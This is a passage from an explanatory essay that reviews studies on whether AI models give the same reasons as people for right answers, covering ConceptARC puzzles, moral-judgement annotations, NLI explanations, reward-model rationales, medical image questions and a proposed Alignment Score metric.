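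Classifying rules takes judgement. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreement. Independent raters had a mean kappa of 0.70, so small differences between solvers are weak evidence of a real difference.

### The middle colour

In another puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received each grid as text, with a number from 0 to 9 in place of each colour.

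o3 gave the intended rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This fits the examples, and it gave the right test grid. Gemini stated a very similar rule and was also right. These invented rows show how that can happen.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 8 3 8 8 | 3 | 3 |
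| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 9 | 2 | 5 |

If the first two rows are the examples and the third is the test, the two rules can't be told apart, because they give different answers only on the fourth row.

The numbers are also arbitrary labels for the colours. If a researcher relabels 5 as 1, the third row becomes 2 1 9. The picture stays the same, but Claude's rule now picks the colour at the left end. A person looking at coloured cells wouldn't think of this rule, because colours have no numerical order.

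### Results with text input

o3 got 77.1% of the grids right at medium effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons. It got 75.6% right when it could also write and run Python code. People got 73% right on their first attempt. The table shows the classes of the rules behind correct grids, with all three models at medium effort and using Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classed |
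|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of that gap comes from unintended rules, because o3 and people stated incorrect rules about equally often.

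Higher accuracy did not mean that a larger share of correct answers came with the intended rule. When o3 went from low to medium effort without Python, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of its correct grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule also rose slightly, from 27.7% to 31.6%. Claude had the lowest accuracy of the three models and the lowest share of correct grids with such rules.

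When o3 got a grid wrong, its rule was correct-unintended 52.1% of the time and correct-intended 9.4% of the time. Combining these figures with those for correct grids shows that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same (95% and 54%), and Claude's are lower but show the same pattern (77% and 36%).

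Unintended rules fit every example by definition, but they worked on the next grid only about half the time. This is the study's best evidence that the difference between intended and unintended rules matters for more than style. Difficulty may explain part of the gap in success rates, since models may resort to odd rules on harder puzzles.

### Unintended rules that are nearly right

Some unintended rules are clearly shortcuts. In an "above and below" puzzle, o3 looked for the colour with the largest number, which happened to mark the out-of-place cells in both examples. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the examples made only two outputs plausible, a line along the top or one down the right side. o3's rule narrowed the answer to these two outputs but didn't include what decides between them, so it would be right about half the time.

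Other unintended rules are harder to dismiss as tricks. For an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini proposed to erase any magenta cell that touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of containment. But "connected to the edge" is close to how a programmer would define "outside", and it works for containers of any shape. The rule would fail on a solid 3 × 3 magenta block outside the container, because the centre cell touches only other magenta cells, but most people would call that a bug in a reasonable rule.

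Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack falls somewhere between. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. Shapes lower in the stack are partly covered, so the rule makes some sense. It would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top.

The 20.9% for o3 therefore measures how often its rules differed from the designers' concepts, not how often they were wrong. It includes both rules based on fragile coincidences and unusual rules that would generalise fairly well. Beger and colleagues describe the common types but don't count how many rules belong to each.

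The researchers also counted words and found that people's rules more often included words for objects, such as "shape" or "line", while models' rules more often included words for parts of a grid, such as "cell", "row" or "value". This fits the classification of the rules, but a solver given rows of numbers has an obvious reason to write about rows and values. The researchers call the count preliminary because they chose the words by hand.

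### Results with images

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received the puzzles as pictures. At medium effort, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without Python and 29.2% with it, but with Python it produced a correct-intended rule in 40.0% of cases. Claude got 6.9% of the grids right and produced a correct-intended rule in 14.4% of cases. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

Many of the failures were errors of perception, such as grids of the wrong size, objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Errors of this kind appeared in 49.1% of o3's answers. A model might give the correct rule, "remove the top and bottom objects", but produce a grid that is one column too narrow. A marker who looked only at the grid would conclude that the model hadn't understood the puzzle.

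Accuracy therefore overstated the quality of the models' rules on text and understated it on images. Images also made the rule harder to find. By the same count, o3 stated an intended rule in about 57% of cases on text. When the puzzles were shown as images, that share fell by 17 points, while o3's grid accuracy fell by 46 points.

### How much of the gap is real?

The 27% and 7% figures don't measure the same thing under the same conditions. The most serious problem with comparing them is that the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind 18.8% of people's correct grids, because the person gave no real answer or an unclear one.

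| Assumption about people's unclassed rules | Unintended or incorrect |
|---|---|
| None were unintended | 7% |
| They resembled the classed rules | 9% |
| Half were unintended | 17% |
| All were unintended | 26% |

In the last case, people would match o3 and do worse than Claude, whose share is about 19%. That seems unlikely, since someone who writes "I followed the pattern" after drawing the right grid may just not want to type more. But the size of the gap depends on these missing rules, and nobody can recover them now.

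The choice of denominator also matters. Across all 480 items, rather than only those with correct grids, o3 gave a correct grid with an intended rule about 55% of the time (0.756 × 0.727). People did so at least 54% of the time (0.73 × 0.74), and up to 68% if all the unclassed rules were intended. If the lower figure for people is right, o3 found the intended rule about as often as they did, and also got many other grids right by other means.

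Another objection is that people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people given rows of digits might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this. They add that others had taken high scores on this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the rules show that the scores don't support that conclusion. Their reply is sound for that claim, but it doesn't establish that people and models would reason differently about the same input, which readers are likely to infer from "27% against 7%".

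When o3 received the puzzles as images and could use Python, 19.3% of its correct grids came with unintended rules, about the same as on text. But Python can convert an image back into numbers. Without Python, o3 got only 59 grids right across its two effort settings, and four of those came with unintended rules (another 14 came with incorrect ones). This is only weak evidence that representing grids as numbers encourages unintended rules, because the 59 grids were probably the easiest ones.

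The stated rules may also not show how anyone solved the puzzle. The models gave theirs in the final answer, after a chain of thought that the researchers didn't classify. People described theirs only for puzzles they had already solved, so they may have tidied up their reasoning afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson warned. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's rule described the grid it had produced, and found that it did in over 90% of cases, so the rules were rarely careless or unrelated to the grid. But any rule that leads to the correct grid passes this check. If Claude had picked the middle cell and then written its rule about rare values, the rule would still have matched the grid.

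### The missing rules behind people's wrong grids

The 2023 study didn't collect rules for wrong grids, so there is no human figure to compare with o3's 52.1%. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found a way to reconstruct such rules from the grids alone, using people's answers to the original ARC puzzles. They started from a short program that solves the puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid the person had drawn. The programs they kept accounted for 49.1% of the wrong attempts they analysed.

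The programs show that people take shortcuts too. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Among programs that fitted only some of a puzzle's examples, the largest group fitted the first one or more. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people check examples in order and stop once a rule seems good enough. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and also found that people often produced the same wrong grid, which would rarely happen through random slips.

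Among the attempts that had a program, only 1.7% had one that fitted all the examples and still produced the person's wrong grid. This is the closest human counterpart to o3's 52.1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different puzzles and the method searches only for programs a few edits away from the intended one. It would probably miss a rule as remote as sorting rare values, whether a person or a model used it.

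The same method gave rates of 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, on 56 puzzles that people and models had all sometimes got wrong. Both rates are higher than the human figure but well below half. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by their programs. The classifiers did better than chance for models less accurate than people, but not reliably for more accurate models. People and models still tended to fail on different puzzles.

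### Does a model give the same rule twice?

Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the items three times, as text and without Python. Overall accuracy and the share of rules in each class stayed stable across runs, but each model's rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the items.

Chance alone would produce some of that agreement. In these runs, o3's rules were intended 59.9% of the time, unintended 31.7% and incorrect 8.5%. If the item made no difference, the classes would match in all three runs about 25% of the time. Any two runs matched 68.1% of the time, against about 47% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.40. The item clearly affects which kind of rule o3 states but doesn't fully determine it. Some of the changes between runs may also come from the raters, who would not always classify the same rule the same way.

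A single run is therefore weak evidence about a model's habits. Claude might state the intended rule for the middle-colour puzzle on its next attempt, which would mean it has no fixed shortcut for that puzzle. The overall shares are much more reliable.

Researchers can't retest a person who remembers the puzzle, but they can compare different people. The human data contain about five classified rules per item, and at least one person gave an intended rule for 476 of the 480 items. The model o3 did so for 412 items across its four text settings, and at least one of the three models did so on at least one attempt for 454.

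### Replacing the digits with symbols

Many of the unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colours, so Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol (0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, and so on) and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They did this with the original ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, but not with ConceptARC.

| Puzzles | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
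|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The puzzles are the same under either code, so a solver who reasons about coloured shapes should do equally well with both. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has overfitted to the digits, adapting too closely to the format it trained on, and suggest that it may also be using numerical shortcuts.

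The drop is good evidence for the first of these, but it doesn't show how much the second contributed. A model that has seen countless grids of digits and few of punctuation may misread the punctuation more often. A cleaner test would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for, which would disrupt rules like "take the largest number" while keeping the notation familiar. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and they didn't classify the rules that GPT-5.2 gave.

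GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when symbols replaced the numbers. This limits how much of its success can be explained by tricks that rely on numerical order.

### What newer models change

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are old by the standards of late 2026. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test newer models, and argue that the difference between performance and competence matters for any model. That is true as a principle, but it doesn't tell anyone whether the 27% still holds.

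Accuracy has since improved. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B solved 86.7% of the original ConceptARC items when they were presented as text, well above o3's score and the 73% for people. But those puzzles have been public since 2023, so they may have been in the model's training data.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of the new test grids right. The researchers judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones, so they see the drop as a possible sign that models had trained on the originals. The new format may also explain some of the drop. The model's score on "count" puzzles fell from 91% to 33%, and the new versions draw the count as stripes across the input grid instead of as a separate bar. There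 are no human scores on the new set to show whether its puzzles are harder than the old ones.

Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of three, so it better tests whether a model has found a rule that generalizes. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%. On about 70% of the puzzles, it solved some grids and failed others that follow the same rule. Unintended rules would produce this pattern, since they work on some grids but not others. So would applying the intended rule but occasionally miscopying a large grid. Mondorf and colleagues didn't classify any stated rules, so they can't tell these two explanations apart.

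One of their experiments does point towards the rules. They trained a small vision model on the new puzzles from scratch. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and for 58.3% when trained on 24. More examples rule out more wrong rules, though they also give such a model more practice at drawing the output.

The researchers also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activations across puzzles. The activations clustered more strongly by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by ConceptARC's concepts. A model organised this way could reliably solve an "inside and outside" puzzle and still describe it in terms the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that the model relies on these groupings to solve puzzles.

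*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original ARC puzzles. It checked whether each model could use a puzzle's rule, rather than classifying a rule stated in words. Each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models got between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids right, but passed all five rule-use tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

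Much of that drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. There is also no formal human baseline, and people might do badly at writing programs or inventing grids. A more telling result is that when a model had written a program that solved the examples and the test grid, but then got one of the other tests wrong, its answer matched its own program only 21% of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore didn't come from consistently following a wrong rule. The model had produced a working rule in one conversation and departed from it in another, so even a correct-intended rule is limited evidence of what a model will do with the next grid.

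## Do people and models give the same reasons for the same judgement?

Each ConceptARC puzzle has one intended rule, so a researcher can check a stated rule against it. Moral questions have no single intended reason to check against. If someone breaks a promise to drive a friend to hospital, one person may call it wrong because of the promise and another because of the harm, and both have a good reason. So a model that gives a different reason from a person's hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Researchers can still ask whether a model and a person give the same reason about as often as two people do, and whether their differences are all in the same direction.

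### The same verdicts on moral questions

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven models 500 short moral items, 100 from each of the five areas of ETHICS, an existing test set. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Three of the models were frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and the other four were smaller and open. Each person and model gave a verdict and a reason.

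| Area | Verdict | Reasons on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Is the act morally wrong? | Any of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect |
| Deontology (duties) | Is the excuse reasonable? | One status: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. In some cases, also the ten principles |
| Justice | Is the expectation reasonable? | Deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or another reason |
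| Utilitarianism | Which option is better? | Free text |
| Virtue | Does the person show this trait? | Free text |

The researchers haven't yet coded the free text, so their comparison of reasons covers only the first three areas.

The frontier models matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Two people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, so judging by verdicts alone, each of these models looks like another human annotator. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the majority verdict of three people varies less than one person's verdict.

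The kappa values for models and people aren't comparable, although they seem to favour the models even more (0.849 to 0.857 with the majority, against 0.755 between people). Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 22% for the models and about 51% for the people.

### Overlap between sets of reasons

Annotators could tick several principles for the same act, so the researchers needed a measure of partial agreement. They used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of reasons that two annotators share by the number that either of them ticked:

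$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose in the hospital case one person ticks promise-keeping and harm, another ticks only promise-keeping, and a model ticks harm and respect. All three call the act wrong. The two people share one of the two reasons they ticked between them, an overlap of 0.5. The model shares one reason out of three with the first person (0.33) and none with the second (0).

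| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Among frontier models | Among open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Deontology principles (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Deontology status (share of pairs that match) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Justice reason (share of pairs that match) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

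On commonsense items, the reasons people and models give overlap at 0.350, compared with only 0.420 between people. The 0.350 pools all seven models, including the weaker ones, so it doesn't describe the frontier models that reached 88% agreement on verdicts.

Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Harm made up 41.3% of the principles people ticked on these items, and respect made up 18.4%. If two annotators each ticked one principle at random at those rates, they would match at least 20% of the time. Above that rough baseline, the gap between 0.350 and 0.420 looks more substantial, though still not huge.

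The frontier models are much more alike (0.687) than people are. If three of them give the same reason for a verdict, that supports the reason much less than if three people had reached it separately.

### "Irrelevant" or "morally wrong"

In one deontology item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives "I stole this car" as an excuse for not paying. All three people and all seven models reject the excuse. Two of the three people mark it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the toll is due, while all seven models mark it morally wrong.

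Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models responded to the theft rather than the link between the excuse and the duty. That may be right, but part of the difference may come from how people and models read the form, because "morally wrong" could describe the theft, the excuse or the refusal to pay. Another item is harder to explain this way. Someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says there is no need, because they walked him yesterday. All three people reject the excuse as irrelevant, but several models reject it as morally wrong, even though there is nothing wrong with walking a dog.

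The same pattern appears across the deontology items. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier and open models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% and 55.8%). Since "irrelevant" was people's most common choice, they must have chosen "morally wrong" less than 37.9% of the time, at least 19 percentage points less often than the frontier models did. If models differed from people only as people differ from each other, the differences would largely cancel out in these totals.

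Totals can't show whether a person and a model gave the same reason for the same item. Suppose a person answers "irrelevant" to one item and "morally wrong" to the next, while a model does the reverse. Their totals are identical even though they disagree on both items. A 19-point gap means that people and models gave different reasons in at least 19% of comparisons, but it doesn't show which items those were or whether the verdicts matched on them.

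A person and a model chose different statuses 46% of the time, and the seven models' verdicts differed from the majority's on about 15% of deontology items on average. Even if every pair that disagreed on the verdict also disagreed on the status, about 30% of pairs would still have agreed on the verdict but not on the status. The same subtraction for two people, using their 12% disagreement on verdicts across all five areas, gives about 25%. Both estimates are rough, because the first uses the majority's verdicts instead of individuals' and the second assumes that deontology is typical of the five areas.

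People and models often reach the same verdict for different stated reasons, but two people do this nearly as often. The models, unlike people, share a tendency to treat a weak excuse as a moral offence.

The other differences are smaller or harder to interpret. On commonsense items, people and models both cite harm most often, but frontier models cite respect more often than people do (25.7% against 18.4%) and cite promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. On deontology items, promise-keeping is the principle people cite most often (26.9%), and models cite it much less.

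On justice items, people chose "deserved" 52.0% of the time and frontier models 44.0%. This gap could reflect different verdicts, because anyone who rejects an expectation will tend to tick "not deserved". In one item, a salesman thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable and the frontier models didn't, so the item can't show whether they give the same reasons for the same verdict.

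To compare whole models, the researchers averaged the gaps between a model's share and the people's share for each category $r$ in the set $R$:

$$\text{Deviation} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \left| P_{\text{model}}(r) - P_{\text{people}}(r) \right|$$

Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Gemini's reasons deviated substantially more. A developer who chose between them by comparing only their verdicts would miss this difference.

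The five annotators share a broadly Central European background, so some apparent differences between people and models may be specific to these five people.

### People who agree for different reasons

Work on natural language inference shows in more detail how people's reasons vary. In this task, an annotator reads two short texts and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

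*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) introduced LiveNLI, a set of 122 natural language inference items for which annotators explained their choices as they made them. On 16 items, about 13%, annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations. The preprint *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes one of these items. Some annotators assumed that both texts were about the same thing and others didn't, but both groups chose "contradiction".

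*LiTEx* (2025) found such variation on 61.2% of 1,002 items from another dataset. Much of the gap between 13% and 61.2% must come from what counts as different. *LiTEx* counts any item whose explanations fall into more than one of eight categories, such as a change of wording, a point the text doesn't mention, or knowledge of the world. Two people who understand a text the same way can easily give explanations that fall into different categories. Annotators in the larger dataset also explained a label after the fact, which may have encouraged them to look for reasons.

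The variation also depends on the label. About 78% of entailment items drew more than one category, compared with 48% of neutral ones. For a neutral item, it is often enough to say that the first text doesn't mention the point.

In some datasets, annotators highlighted the words that mattered to them, but two people can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one LiTEx example, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", which would count as perfect agreement if only the highlights were compared. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska.

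Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight categories to LiveNLI and a second dataset, VariErr. They counted how often pairs of explanations from four annotators in each dataset fell in the same category.

| How the four labels split | Same category, VariErr | Same category, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three and one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
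| Two and two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In VariErr, people who agree on the label are clearly more likely to share a reason, but in LiveNLI agreeing makes almost no difference. Even in VariErr, when everyone chose the same label, about a quarter of the pairs of people gave different kinds of reason.

The researchers also found that sharing a reason predicts sharing a label better than the reverse. This is partly because there are eight categories of reason and only three labels, and some categories nearly determine the label. Someone who says "the text doesn't mention it" will usually choose neutral, but someone who chooses entailment could have any of several reasons.

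One item shows how loosely an annotator's label and reason can be connected. The first text says that an author began with hunches about management, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The second says that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the author had evidence for the hunches. Another chose it because the first text never said they were unrealistic. A third gave much the same reason as the second but chose "neutral", which is the label that reason supports, so the second annotator had a poor reason for choosing "contradiction".

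Models don't reproduce this variety unless prompted to. In *LiTEx*, GPT-4o wrote several explanations for each item's label. The researchers plotted all the explanations on a two-dimensional map of meaning and drew a boundary around the model's. At least one human explanation fell inside the boundary for 21.6% of items. When the prompt described the eight categories, the share rose to 56.1%.

The share of the human area that GPT-4o covered rose from 16.5% to 49.3%, but the share of its own area that overlapped with people's stayed under 6%. This suggests that the model's explanations simply spread over about three times as much of the map, so the increase in coverage is less of an improvement than it seems.

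### Training a judge with and without reasons

The reasons behind a verdict matter in practice when the verdict is used to train a model. A reward model scores other models' answers, and developers use the scores to train those models. They usually train the reward model itself on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some reward models write out reasons before choosing, so researchers can compare both their reasons and their choices with people's.

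*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using 1,000 pairs of answers that experts had already compared in writing. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into atomic points, each a single specific criticism. It then removed vague remarks, merged duplicates and dropped points on which the experts contradicted each other. Each pair that was kept had three to seven points.

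Each model under test then chose an answer and listed its reasons, typically five, in order of importance. Another model compared this list with the experts' points and scored each match from 0 to 1. No reason could match more than one point, so a model couldn't collect credit several times for a broad remark like "B follows the instructions better". If $S_k$ is the best total score for item $k$ and $H_k$ is the set of experts' points, the rationale consistency over $N$ items is

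$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

In one item, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

- A never mentions the name of the game.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the experts' four points and scored 0.75. o3-mini's reasons were B's emojis, its clear labels and its heading, which promised fewer than 100 characters. None of these matched the experts' points, so it scored 0. Across the test, the two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

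The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. That score is hard to interpret because the researchers merged the experts' comments into one list, so we can't tell how closely one expert's points would match another's. A model also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed, and no penalty for adding a false criticism.

The score is more useful for tracking how training changes a model. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a reward model on the experts' choices alone and another on their choices and reasons.

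| Training | Rationale consistency, main test | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Choices only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Choices and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on choices alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Both versions received nearly the same reward for their choices during training, so the rewards didn't reveal the poorer reasons. We would expect this from Ye and colleagues' argument about rewarding right answers. If a model gets no more reward for checking a character limit than for praising the emojis, the reward does not encourage it to keep checking.

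The second version earned a reward only when its choice was right, and the size of the reward depended on its reasons:

$$\text{reward} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k}_{\text{reasons}} \times \underbrace{c}_{\text{choice}}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches an expert's point and 0 if it doesn't, $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match, and $c$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose the experts made four points and the model's first and third reasons match. It scores (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it scores (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or about 0.16, so a model scores higher when it puts the important reasons first.

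With this reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared (0.05%). The rise to 0.37 is less impressive, because training rewarded much the same thing the test measures. On creative writing, which came from different annotators, the gain over the untrained model was only about 0.01.

The benefit is more convincing on tests that score only the choice. The larger reward model scored 75.7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, when trained on choices alone, and 82.0% when it also learned from reasons. On RM-Bench, the scores were 84.9% and 87.1%. Learning the experts' reasons seems to have helped the model choose better, including on material the experts never saw.

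Rewarding the model only for its reasons didn't work, because it listed good reasons and then made choices inconsistent with them. A reward model can therefore learn to produce an expert's reasons without using them to choose.

The researchers call right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety the term usually means that a model behaves well during training so it can pursue different goals later. o3-mini gave its poor reasons openly, and nothing in these results suggests that it was hiding anything.

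### Correct diagnoses with flawed reasons

Medical images offer a firmer check, because a finding is either in the picture or not. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. For each question, the model had to write three separate sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge it recalled, and its reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians checked these sections against the official explanations, each for questions in their own specialty.

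GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8% correctly without looking anything up, which is not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flaw in at least one section of its explanation.

| Section | Flawed, among right answers |
|---|---|
| Describing the image | 27.2% |
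| Recalling medical knowledge | 8.9% |
| Reasoning step by step | 12.4% |

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right eye condition without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar one. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, reasoned partly correctly but got the answer wrong in a case from *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, which scores models against reasons written by experts.

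The 35.5% depends heavily on the raters. Only one physician checked each question, and the guidelines allowed a mark of "partially correct" for missing minor details, so some of the flaws may be small. When additional physicians rated 34 of the cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.698 for the reasoning but only 0.470 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. The raters may also have missed some flaws. Raters tended to find more in specialties where the physician had answered more questions correctly. Although there were only nine specialties, this suggests that weaker raters missed flaws.

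Jin and colleagues didn't rate the physicians' reasons, and a physician who picks the right diagnosis from five options may also have misread part of the image. The study therefore shows that GPT-4V often gave faulty reasons for right answers, but not that its reasons were worse than the physicians'.

A model can sometimes get the answer without the picture. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced a heart tracing with a blank image, several of the four models confidently described findings that fitted the answer they had chosen. When the same question came with different images, models sometimes gave the same answer and supported it with contradictory descriptions. The models seem to have chosen an answer first and justified it afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson suspected people of doing.

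Later models vary in how much they use the images. According to *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, o3 got 72% on Japan's radiology board examination with the images and 67% without them, so most of its right answers probably didn't depend on the images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* covers models from late 2025, and images still made no significant difference to GPT-5.1's accuracy and helped Claude models only modestly. Gemini 3 Pro made better use of them, and few of its descriptions received poor ratings. That is real progress since GPT-4V, but it doesn't show how far the 35.5% has fallen, because that figure measures the share of right answers that hide a flaw, not the share of descriptions rated poor.

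## Can agreement in reasoning be measured without a task-specific metric?

The studies of puzzles compared rules, the study of moral judgements compared principles that annotators had ticked, and the physicians who checked GPT-4V marked its image descriptions. These are all task-specific metrics, which rely on knowledge that researchers built in for one kind of task, such as which arithmetic steps are legal. Their results therefore can't show whether a model agrees with people more closely in ethics than in medicine. A general score would work on any pair of traces without such built-in knowledge. Researchers have proposed several candidates, but nobody has shown that one works.

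### What a general score would have to do

The examples so far suggest five requirements.

- It should ignore wording, step size and the order of independent steps.
- It should accept several valid methods, so that A isn't penalised for dividing 9 by 3.
- It should react clearly to one unsound load-bearing step, however many other steps match.
- It should allow for chance, and for the fact that people also reason differently from each other.
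- It should predict something that the label doesn't, such as how the solver will do on a different item.

Accepting other methods seems to conflict with measuring agreement, since A and H solve the puzzle differently. Comparing A with many people reduces the conflict, because A's trace can then match the traces of people who also divide.

### The Alignment Score

The Alignment Score is one of the most explicit attempts at a general metric. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a "task-agnostic" signal of reasoning quality. It compares a model's chain of thought with a reference chain that people prefer.

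The calculation starts inside each chain. A natural language inference model reads every pair of statements in the chain and gives the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the inference model is about the pair:

$$u_{ij} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The value is 0 if the inference model is certain and about 1.58 if it finds all three relations equally likely. These values fill a matrix with one row and one column for each statement. Wang and colleagues take the entries above the diagonal and divide them by their total, so that they sum to 1. They do the same for the reference chain, which gives two lists of shares, $p$ and $p^{\text{ref}}$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the lists are:

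$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{p^{\text{ref}} + p}{2}$$

Here $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_x p_x \log_2 (p_x / m_x)$. With base-2 logarithms, $D$ ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap, and the Alignment Score is $100 \times (1 - D)$.

These invented figures are for two chains of three statements each.

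| Pair of statements | Reference entropy | Reference share | Model entropy | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.50 |

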